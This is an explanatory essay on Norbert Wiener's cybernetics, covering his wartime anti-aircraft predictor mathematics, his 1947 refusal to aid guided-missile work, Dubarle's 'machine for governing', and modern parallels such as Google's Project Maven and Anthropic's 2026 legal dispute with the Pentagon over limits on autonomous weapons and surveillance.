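# Early cybernetics warnings about autonomous weapons and automated escalation

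## What was cybernetics, and how did it grow out of anti-aircraft fire?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in 1947 and published its founding book in 1948. He came to it by working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. For the rest of his life he warned in print about the dangers of letting machines make military decisions, including whether to start a nuclear war. Those warnings still come up in arguments about autonomous weapons.

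Wiener, a child prodigy, earned a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen, according to a biographical review in The New York Review of Books. Unusually, he was as happy with engineers' problems as with pure mathematics. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) took the field's name from the Greek word for steersman. "Governor" comes from the same word through Latin, and he meant the name to recall James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that keep an engine at a steady speed.

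The central idea is feedback, which means using the results of an action to adjust the next one. Negative feedback reduces a deviation, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation and can make a process run away, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. A servomechanism is a device that corrects its own motion by comparing where it is with where it should be. Wiener's example was a ship's steering engine. The helmsman turns the wheel, and steam drives the tiller for as long as its angle differs from the wheel's. If friction holds the tiller back, the difference persists, so more steam enters until the tiller reaches the right angle.

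A device controlled by negative feedback typically fails by swinging further and further to either side of its target. Suppose it checks its error once a second and moves back by some multiple of it. If it moves back by half the error, an error of 10 metres shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If it moves back by two and a half times the error, 10 metres on one side becomes 15 on the other, then 22.5 on the first side, and the swings grow without limit. Delay can cause the same swings, because a late correction pushes a rudder that has already passed its mark. Engineers call this hunting, and Wiener later encountered it, first in his circuits and then in the human hand.

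### The gunnery problem

An anti-aircraft predictor estimates where an aircraft will be when a shell arrives. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high bomber, and *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942), Wiener's final report to the government, included test courses with flight times of up to about 35 seconds. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second travels two kilometres in 20 seconds, so a gunner who aims directly at it misses by that distance. In his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), Wiener compared the task to shooting ducks on the wing. Gunners firing at ships and forts had time to work out their aim with crude manual devices, but against aircraft, the machinery that pointed the gun had to do the calculation.

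The simplest predictor measures the aircraft's speed and direction and extends its path in a straight line. That works until the aircraft turns even slightly. If the aircraft accelerates sideways at a steady 0.5 metres per second squared, about a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity, it shifts sideways by half the acceleration times the square of the time. After 20 seconds, the shift is ½ × 0.5 × 400, or 100 metres. Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards (37 metres) as a hit, so this is a clear miss. The path would still look nearly straight on a map, since it is an arc of a circle 20 kilometres in radius. Because the shift grows with the square of the time, it is only 25 metres after 10 seconds but more than 300 after 35.

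A pilot under fire cannot dodge at will, so his path has regularities that a machine might use to predict it. Too sharp a turn makes him black out and may break up the plane. Moving the controls changes the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only after that its position. A frightened pilot also tends to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener conceded that without such limits, a pilot with the cunning of a good poker player would usually get away.

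In January 1943, Wiener wrote to Warren Weaver, the official who supervised the project, that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more bent a plane's path too much for any prediction to be worthwhile. That left the pilot who tries to fly straight but doesn't quite manage it because of bumpy air and imperfect control.

### Forecasting from past statistics

In September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity" in which to be useful (quoted in Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). By that winter he had a government contract and a partner, the engineer Julian Bigelow.

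Wiener's first idea was to build a circuit that came as close to perfect foresight as a circuit can using only past and present data. He tried it on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer at MIT, and it followed smooth curves well. But when he and Bigelow gave it a path made of two straight lines meeting at an angle, it oscillated violently at the corner. Improving its performance on smooth curves made it behave worse at corners. In his memoir, Wiener recalled deciding that this conflict was inherent in prediction. He compared it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can determine exactly both a particle's position and its speed at the same time.

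So a predictor could be the best only for a given population of paths, and finding the best one meant collecting statistics on how aircraft fly.

Wiener and Bigelow first defined the best predictor as the one that minimized the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over the whole flight. Next they used autocorrelation to measure how strongly a flight's past was tied to its future. They multiplied each reading by the reading a fixed number of seconds later and averaged the products. A large average meant that the earlier reading was a good guide to the later one. Finally, they solved for the weight that each past reading should carry in the forecast.

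The simplest case has only one past reading. Let *x* be the aircraft's present deviation from its average course and *y* its deviation when the shell arrives, both scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The forecast is some multiple *a* of the present value. Its mean-square error works out as

1 − 2*ar* + *a*²

which is smallest when *a* equals *r*. The best linear forecast is therefore the correlation times the present value, and the error that remains is 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.6, the predictor should expect six-tenths of today's deviation, and 64 per cent of the variance stays unexplained. That may sound poor, but the obvious alternatives are worse. Assuming that the deviation will persist in full (*a* = 1) leaves an error of 0.8, and ignoring the present altogether (*a* = 0) leaves 1.

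Wiener's full calculation for real flights used eleven position readings, taken one second apart, to forecast an aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead. It added a weighted sum of the ten movements between readings to the present position. Wiener first separated the aircraft's motion from the errors of the men tracking it. There were markedly fewer fluctuations with periods of about 13.5 seconds, so he treated the faster ones as tracking error and the slower ones as the aircraft's motion. For a continuous signal, the same reasoning leads to an integral equation close to one Wiener had studied with the mathematician Eberhard Hopf. A circuit of ordinary electrical parts could carry out the solution. Wiener acknowledged that Andrei Kolmogorov in Russia had reached an essentially similar method somewhat earlier.

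Wiener's method depends on two assumptions. The first is that flights are similar enough for statistics from one to apply to the next, which Wiener called a question of fact. The second is that minimising squared error is a fair substitute for maximising hits, which is what the army wanted. Wiener himself listed the faults in this substitute. Squared error treats a shell that bursts a mile from the plane as far worse than one that bursts 100 yards away, though both are useless. It also favours closer bursts within 40 yards, where any burst destroys the plane. He used squared error because he could find no manageable mathematics for maximising hits.

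### The tests of 1942 and 1943

The first tests took place indoors. Bigelow built a rig in which clockwork moved a spot of light and a person turned a crank to chase it with a second spot. The crank controlled the second spot's speed rather than its position, and weights and springs made it feel unnatural to turn, so nobody could follow accurately. The resulting wobble stood in for an aircraft's path. After Wiener and Bigelow tuned the circuit to the autocorrelation of a person's earlier runs, it predicted that person's next movements to what Wiener called a very significant degree.

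The machine's predictions covered only very short times. The memoir gives about half a second, and *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview about Galison's work on Wiener, puts the limit at a couple of seconds. A shell's flight lasted at least ten times as long as either figure. The interview adds that the administrators who came to see the machine found it uncanny, and that a machine tuned to one person did much worse when tried on another.

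The Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina supplied tracking records of two flights, courses 303 and 304. Wiener compared his statistical forecast with a much cruder "memory-point" method, which takes the aircraft's movement over the last ten seconds, doubles it, and adds it to the present position. In January 1943 he ran a second comparison that included a method by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which draws a straight line from a remembered point through the present one, and a version of that method with Wiener's statistical correction. The counts below are calculated hits (forecasts that fell within 40 yards) and can be compared only within the same date.

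| Calculation | Method | Hits, course 303 | Hits, course 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Statistical, using ten seconds of past | 43 | 48 |
| December 1942 | Memory point ten seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| January 1943 | Bode, fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| January 1943 | Bode, memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| January 1943 | Bode with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

On course 303, from which Wiener had drawn his statistics, the December forecast had a smaller mean-square error than the crude method, came closer to the aircraft 67 per cent of the time, and scored two more hits. Course 304 was the fair test because the weights came from the other flight. There the forecast's mean-square error was still slightly smaller, but the crude method scored five more hits. Over both flights, the forecast did well on mean-square error, the measure its designers had chosen, and was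 closer to the aircraft more often, but it scored slightly fewer hits, which were what the army cared about.

The January results were no better. Wiener remarked that he could easily find statistical methods that gained a few hits on one course or the other, but none that gained on both. A statistician today would call that overfitting. Two flights were also far too few, and he thought a proper design would need tens and probably hundreds. He recommended the work for a long-term military programme and told Weaver that any great improvement was too distant to matter in the current war.

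Wiener and Bigelow's machine never reached the field. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, the army could not wait for it and chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories that it could mass-produce sooner. From 1944 the proximity fuse, which uses radar to set off a shell near its target, made the Bell system good enough. Time surely mattered, but Wiener's own figures suggest that more of it would not have made the design succeed. He wrote in December 1942 that existing equipment was already much closer than he had expected to the best that any apparatus could achieve. He was convinced that the main obstacle was the aircraft's chance to change its path during the shell's 20-second flight, and no circuit could remove that. He expected his method to show its advantage at shorter ranges, but there it would compete with light automatic guns whose crews could watch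 their tracer fire and correct their aim by eye. He advised putting the effort into faster production and simpler use.

The mathematics proved more useful in the war than the machine. Wiener set it out in a government monograph, which was sent to Washington early in 1942, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*. Engineers nicknamed it the "yellow peril" after its yellow cover. The equations for forecasting a noisy signal can also be used to separate the signal from the noise. Designers of gun controls used them to smooth tracking data, and communication engineers continued to use them after the war.

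### Pilot and gunner as servomechanisms

In most anti-aircraft systems of the time, a gunner kept the target in his sights by hand, and his errors went into the predictor along with the aircraft's motion. The target was also flown by a human pilot. To calculate the behaviour of the whole system, Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe the gunner, the pilot and the machinery in the same terms. They understood the machinery much better than the psychology, so they looked for a mechanical equivalent of the two men.

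Wiener and Bigelow found negative feedback in both human and machine control. A gunner sees that his sights are off the target and moves to close the gap, and a pilot corrects his course in much the same way. In a powered gun turret, the difference between where the gun points and where it should point drives the motor. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if people really steer themselves this way, human control should also fail in the way feedback fails. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether there was a disorder in which a patient is steady at rest but, on reaching for something, swings wider and wider until the attempt fails. Rosenblueth immediately recognized this as purpose tremor, which often results from injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement.

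One matching symptom suggests, but doesn't establish, that the nervous system works like a turret motor. But it persuaded the three men to write a general paper. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that scientists could speak of purpose in both machines and animals without saying anything about minds. It considered only inputs and outputs, and defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. It defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to something else in space or time.

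They then divided purposeful behaviour by how it uses information. A frog striking at a fly has no feedback to guide it, because it receives no signals from the fly once the strike has begun. A target-seeking torpedo receives signals from its target on the way and uses the remaining error to correct its course. Some feedback behaviour also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. In this scheme, a clock has no purpose of its own because its movement tends towards no final state. An ordinary gun has none either, because it can be fired at random as readily as at a target.

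The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition ruled nothing out, since a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve could be said to have midnight as its goal. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener and a co-author replied by accepting that even a weighted roulette wheel counts as purposeful, though only passively, unlike a guided missile. Taylor had a point about the phrase "may be interpreted", whose vagueness the three authors had admitted in the paper. Their narrower notion, behaviour controlled by its own remaining error, survives the objection better because one can test for it. The torpedo turns back towards the ship when pushed off course, and the clock does nothing comparable.

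The idea spread through meetings. Rosenblueth presented it in New York in 1942, and in the winter of 1943–44 Wiener and John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory, brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton. Wiener recalled that by the end they were borrowing one another's vocabulary, using "memory" and "feedback" for both nerves and circuits. The field had no name until Wiener's 1948 book gave it one, along with a wide audience. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere at MIT were also joining control to communication in the same years, through their work on gun-aiming problems. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* lists at least three independent discoveries of the same concepts, by Ashby, Schmidt and Sommerhoff. Galison has argued that the field's wartime origin had a lasting effect on it.

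In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described the predictor as an early learning machine, his term for a machine that changes its own policy in light of past results. In 1942, people had done the learning through long calculations of autocorrelations. But Wiener pointed out that a computer could gather the statistics and adjust the predictor by itself, and that the same principle already applied to programs that improved at checkers with practice.

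### Wiener's writings on war and machines

Wiener had by then long since broken with military work. His main publications on the subject run as follows:

- 1947: "A Scientist Rebels", in *The Atlantic Monthly*
- 1948: *Cybernetics*
- 1950: *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a companion book for general readers
- 1954: a revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*
- 1960: "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", in *Science*
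- 1961: the second edition of *Cybernetics*, with a new chapter on learning machines
- 1964: *God and Golem, Inc.*

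## Why did Norbert Wiener refuse to help with guided missiles?

Late in 1946, a researcher working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of an out-of-print paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused to help, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". The historian Ronald Kline writes in *Wiener, Norbert* that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it a month later.

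The magazine did not name the company. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies it as Boeing, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* says the request came from the Air Force. Both may be right, since Boeing was developing missiles for the army's air arm at the time. Wiener didn't name the paper, but it was probably the yellow-covered monograph on prediction, whose methods could also help a missile follow a moving target.

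### The argument of the letter

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) described the custom of scholars giving scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it. He thought this custom had become unsafe because the government had used knowledge supplied by physicists to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Providing information was therefore "not a necessarily innocent act", he argued, and scientists who had become arbiters of life and death needed to consider who was asking for it.

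Wiener also disliked official secrecy as a way to limit what scientists pass on. Wartime rules had restricted discussion between people working on related projects, or even on the same one. He expected that keeping such rules in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. So he chose to be his own censor. He admitted this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept censorship in which he had no part. He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it.

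Wiener wrote that, in the present state of civilization, spreading information about a weapon makes it practically certain that someone will use it. He thought the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they would not protect American civilians at all. He compared their use to extending kamikaze tactics to whole nations, and thought that owning them would only endanger the United States by encouraging the arrogance of its military.

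Wiener did not want to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", so he concluded that he had to take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He was also sending the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions if they received similar requests.

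Wiener's claim that guided missiles could only be used to kill civilians indiscriminately is the weakest step in his argument. It fits the German V-2 rocket, which typically missed by several kilometres and so was too inaccurate to target anything much smaller than a city. But in 1943 a German guided bomb had sunk a military target, the Italian battleship *Roma*. Boeing's main missile project in 1946, GAPA, was for shooting down aircraft. If the researcher was working on GAPA, Wiener was refusing to help with a defensive weapon similar in purpose to the anti-aircraft predictor he had worked on during the war.

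Wiener's prediction that such weapons would be used has a mixed record. Armies have fired guided missiles in many wars since 1947, but none of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons has used one in war since Nagasaki. His phrase "practically certain" was too strong, at least for nuclear weapons, which worried him most.

I don't think Wiener's refusal needs either claim in its full strength. A more modest version is that the people who would control these missiles had recently bombed cities and might well do so again, and he did not want to help.

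In the letter, Wiener objected to indiscriminate killing and to the people who would give the orders. He did not discuss machines making decisions. He would have objected just as much to a missile that hit its target exactly if its commanders had aimed it at a city.

### Leaving military work

According to The New York Review of Books, Wiener decided after the atomic bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry, and to spend much of his time educating the public about new technology. In the month the letter appeared, he withdrew from a symposium on calculating machines that Harvard was holding with the Navy. According to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), he also turned down research grants from the Defense Department.

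Most of the money for computing came from the military or from agencies close to it, and Triclot writes that Wiener's refusal led him to leave the field and design artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. Triclot sees the refusal as more than a personal boycott, because he thinks Wiener wanted cybernetics to be a rival model of science, in which open work on medicine and society would replace secret work on weapons.

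If so, the plan failed in the United States. In the 1950s, American cybernetics was based in two military-funded laboratories, one at MIT and one at the University of Illinois. Technology and Society reports Kline's view that Wiener missed out on acclaim he might have won by continuing to contribute to military projects. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner, not Wiener, to head its new cybernetics research unit.

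Wiener continued the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing in August 1947 that the armed services were not fit to hand out money for education and science. *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947) discussed the question in the same issue. In 1948 the *Bulletin* published Wiener's "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years". He had not changed his mind, and he thought scientists were losing their independence even faster than he had feared. He still saw no reason to give his results to an army officer or a company scientist if he expected them to misuse the work.

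### Could one scientist's refusal achieve anything?

Wiener did not claim to be keeping anything from the missile builders. The government owned the paper, and he told the researcher to request it there. Anyone could get it with enough effort, so he could "only protest *pro forma*", meaning for form's sake. He was glad that the paper was hard to find mainly because this let him raise the moral issue.

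Later events made the protest even more of a formality. In 1949 the yellow-covered monograph was published as a book that any missile engineer could buy. Kolmogorov had also worked out the mathematics first, so Wiener could not have kept it from the world. Wiener seems to have come to think the same about his inventions generally. Triclot describes him as first thinking that he could destroy or withhold his work, then realizing that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences, and that it was better to publicize the dangers as much as possible.

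James Fenwick, a Trotskyist writer, discussed the letter that spring in the newspaper *Labor Action*. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called it the credo of "an honest and courageous man". A week later he argued that it would not work, because nobody can tell which discoveries will have military uses, so a scientist who suppresses some results for this reason ought, by the same logic, to suppress all of them. This is a good objection to Wiener's promise about future publications. It is much weaker against the refusal itself, because the researcher had told Wiener exactly what he was working on.

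Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles while condoning the same slaughter by area bombing. Wiener had not condoned area bombing in the letter, and his phrase about bombing defenceless peoples seems to cover it. Fenwick's stronger point was that scientists had taken the idea of an atomic bomb to the government and pushed it past unimaginative officers. That makes it hard to blame "militarists" alone, and Wiener himself had volunteered for war work in 1940.

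Fenwick's main complaint was about money. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and serious research now needed resources that only big business or the state could provide. An individual could make a "brave but utopian gesture", but the system would carry on without him. Fenwick's remedy was socialism, though one can accept his diagnosis without it. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* later argued similarly, without proposing socialism, that most jobs in science depended directly or indirectly on military agencies, so scientists did not need bribes to work on weapons.

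John von Neumann, who had organized the Princeton meeting with Wiener during the war, made the opposite choice. He built a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study with military money, hired Wiener's former partner Bigelow as its chief engineer, and used the machine for hydrogen bomb calculations. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired the committee that advised the Air Force on long-range missiles. Hydrogen warheads were becoming light enough for a rocket to carry, and were so destructive that a miss of two or three nautical miles would matter little. His committee therefore recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement of about 1,500 feet and speeding up development of the Atlas missile. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in 1959.

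A weapon that can miss by three miles and still be effective is very close to what Wiener had described in 1947. But von Neumann, who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, could reply that the Soviets were building one too. They successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had. Von Neumann, unlike Wiener, had influence over how soon America got its missiles and what kind it got. But Wiener remained free to criticize the whole enterprise in public, which an adviser with a security clearance could not easily do.

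That freedom is the basis of the modern case for refusal. Technology and Society presents Wiener as a model for engineers because he spoke out, and connects him with later groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, which physicists founded at MIT in 1969. It is hard to say how much he influenced them. Still, a public refusal can affect what other people are willing to do, even if what the refuser withholds is easy to get elsewhere. Refusal might also have a direct effect if enough people follow, or if the refuser is a supplier the military would struggle to replace.

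### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract to supply software for Project Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone video, so that human analysts would have less footage to watch. The employees wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen people resigned.

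Google defended the work as non-offensive, since the software only flagged images for people to review. But in June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The employees achieved much more than Wiener had, because Google depended on scarce engineers and had to care about losing them. But they did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon expanded with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025. The employees had changed Google's conduct for several years, with little visible effect on what the military could do.

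### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, was in a stronger position than Wiener because the military was already using its product. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025. She also wrote that the company's terms for this work had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

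In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

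In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused on the company's behalf two days later, for reasons very different from Wiener's. He supported military use of AI in general, called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that such weapons did not yet have proper oversight. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Wiener distrusted the commanders and would have objected even to a missile that worked perfectly, whereas Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about the technology, and better technology and oversight could in principle remove it. Amodei did object on principle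 to mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. She also noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon installed it, and could enforce its two limits only through the contract. In her view, the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier,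 but not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges thought that this law concerned the company's actions, not its motives. They held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model after delivery. But as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing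 that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The best argument against Anthropic is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights because, unlike companies, they answer to the public for it. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. This argument would not apply to Wiener, who declined the business altogether. It has some force against a supplier, since a military that relies on a tool needs to know it will work when ordered. But Anthropic had stated its limits from the start, and Amodei had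 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. Those facts support letting the contract end, but they don't obviously support a designation that also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Seventeen former national security officials raised a further concern in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that if the Pentagon can blacklist a company over any safeguard it dislikes, other AI developers will be less willing to adopt safeguards. Wiener hoped that a public refusal would lead others to refuse too, but public punishment can deter them.

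Anthropic has so far refused to agree to the two uses, at a cost it puts at billions of dollars in lost business. The refusal has not stopped the Pentagon from seeking the same capabilities elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

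On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December 2026. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

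## Why did Wiener at first fear the people behind the machines more than the machines?

Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, worked out in the late 1940s how a computer could play chess. He suggested that such a program might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener told readers that Shannon was not "talking moonshine" but discussing "a most imminent and dangerous contingency".

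Shannon had made a milder claim in his 1950 paper on computer chess, which listed strategic decisions in simplified military operations among several possible uses, along with translating languages and routing telephone calls. But Wiener knew that the book on game theory by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had made a deep impression in Washington, and a chess program let a computer do that kind of reasoning.

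No computer can play chess by working out every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each player gives 900 possibilities, two moves each give 810,000, and three give 729 million. For a game of fifty moves, the number has nearly 150 digits. Wiener thought the computers of his day could just about look two moves ahead in the time that the rules allow. Shannon's program would therefore stop there and score each resulting position on the pieces left, how well they protected one another and how much of the board they controlled. If the position was unsettled, such as when one side could take an important piece, the program would look a little further. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that the program would play like a strong amateur and perhaps a master.

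A general has no complete theory of war either, but he might still use a machine that looks a short way ahead and scores the results, provided somebody specifies what to score.

The first edition of the book, four years earlier, had been an openly political protest. Wiener warned against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines and attacked organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, which he thought were an ideal of fascists and of strong men in business and government. As an engineer who worked on feedback, he also saw this as bad design, because a leader who hears nothing back cannot correct his mistakes. Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote about Wiener's life and introduced a 1989 reprint of the book, found the 1954 edition more philosophical and missed the "bluntness and pungency" of the first. Heims was not surprised that a publisher would want a different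 emphasis at the height of McCarthyism. Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and other projects, and took no great interest in the revision. The 1954 text still has a chapter on machines with "very sinister possibilities", and most of it concerns the people who would own them.

### Dubarle's machine for governing

Wiener took his main example from Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a Dominican friar and philosopher who had trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after it came out, under a headline about the prospect of a *machine à gouverner*, or machine for governing. He had few computers to draw on, as Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*. France had none, and hardly any existed elsewhere.

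Dubarle's hypothetical machine combined parts that engineers had built or could at least imagine. The anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities, so a machine could in principle forecast human affairs, even though they are never certain. A chess machine could pick a favourable move, so a machine could also pick a favourable policy, as long as politics is a game in von Neumann's sense. A state that combined the two, and gave them data on production, markets and average psychology, would become the shrewdest player in every field and the only one coordinating all the others. Simply by playing, without needing violence, it would force its opponents to choose between cooperating with its plan and almost immediate ruin.

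Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, and he was not sure that it could ever work. The rules of human games are incomplete and change as the players react to the results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. Dubarle thought forecasts could be stable only if most people either were so unaware of what was happening that better-informed players could exploit them, perhaps by deliberately dulling their awareness, or willingly left their decisions to a few privileged leaders. He feared a world state that made the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice.

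Wiener quoted much of this in his own rather loose translation. The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), distinguishes the *meneurs*, who lead the game, from the mass of other participants. Wiener called them all "players", which blurs the point he most wanted to make.

Wiener feared that one person or a small group could use the machine to increase their control over everybody else. He did not fear the machine itself, which he called "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He also thought leaders could do without the machine, if they governed by methods as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

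Wiener thought people were still safe because no machine could yet account for the huge range of things they might do. A machine could therefore only dominate a society whose members hardly differed from one another. Together with Dubarle's conditions for a stable forecast, this implies that if the machine works better on people who are alike, its owner has a reason to make them alike, whether by propaganda or by leaving them fewer choices. Wiener's predictor had relied on a similar limit on choice, since a pilot under fire had few options.

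This reassurance held only while the machines were poor forecasters. A better forecaster could cope with more variety, and Wiener's "yet" suggests that he knew this. The 1954 text also briefly warns that a machine able to learn will not necessarily make decisions that people would find acceptable, an idea he discussed at much greater length later.

Dubarle soon became less alarmed. In September 1950 he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was plenty of time to think about it. Triclot notes that in the same issue the journal's editor, Albert Béguin, continued the attack on technocrats who wanted to run societies by efficiency and statistics alone.

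### Game theory in Washington and Moscow

Wiener thought that a sort of machine for governing was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of groups of officials applying game theory, with no computer at its centre. In game theory, each player looks for the strategy that best serves his purposes, assuming that his opponents are doing the same.

A small example gives an idea of the reasoning. Suppose that a bomber can attack one of two targets, worth 3 points and 1 point, and that the defender has guns for only one of them. A bomber that meets the guns gains nothing. If it always went for the better target, the defender would always guard it, so the bomber has to be unpredictable. Let it attack the better target with probability *p*. Its average gain is then

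- 1 − *p* if the defender guards the better target
- 3*p* if the defender guards the other one

The bomber does best against a clever defender by making these equal, which means attacking the better target only a quarter of the time (*p* = ¼). It will then gain ¾ of a point on average whatever the defender does. By the same reasoning, the defender should guard the better target three-quarters of the time.

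Wiener suspected that the Russians had improved on this. Most American work assumed players with unlimited capabilities, he wrote, while the Russians seemed to allow for psychological limits and especially for fatigue. In the example, a tired defender might fall into the habit of always guarding the better target. An attacker who noticed could bomb the other target every time and gain a full point instead of ¾.

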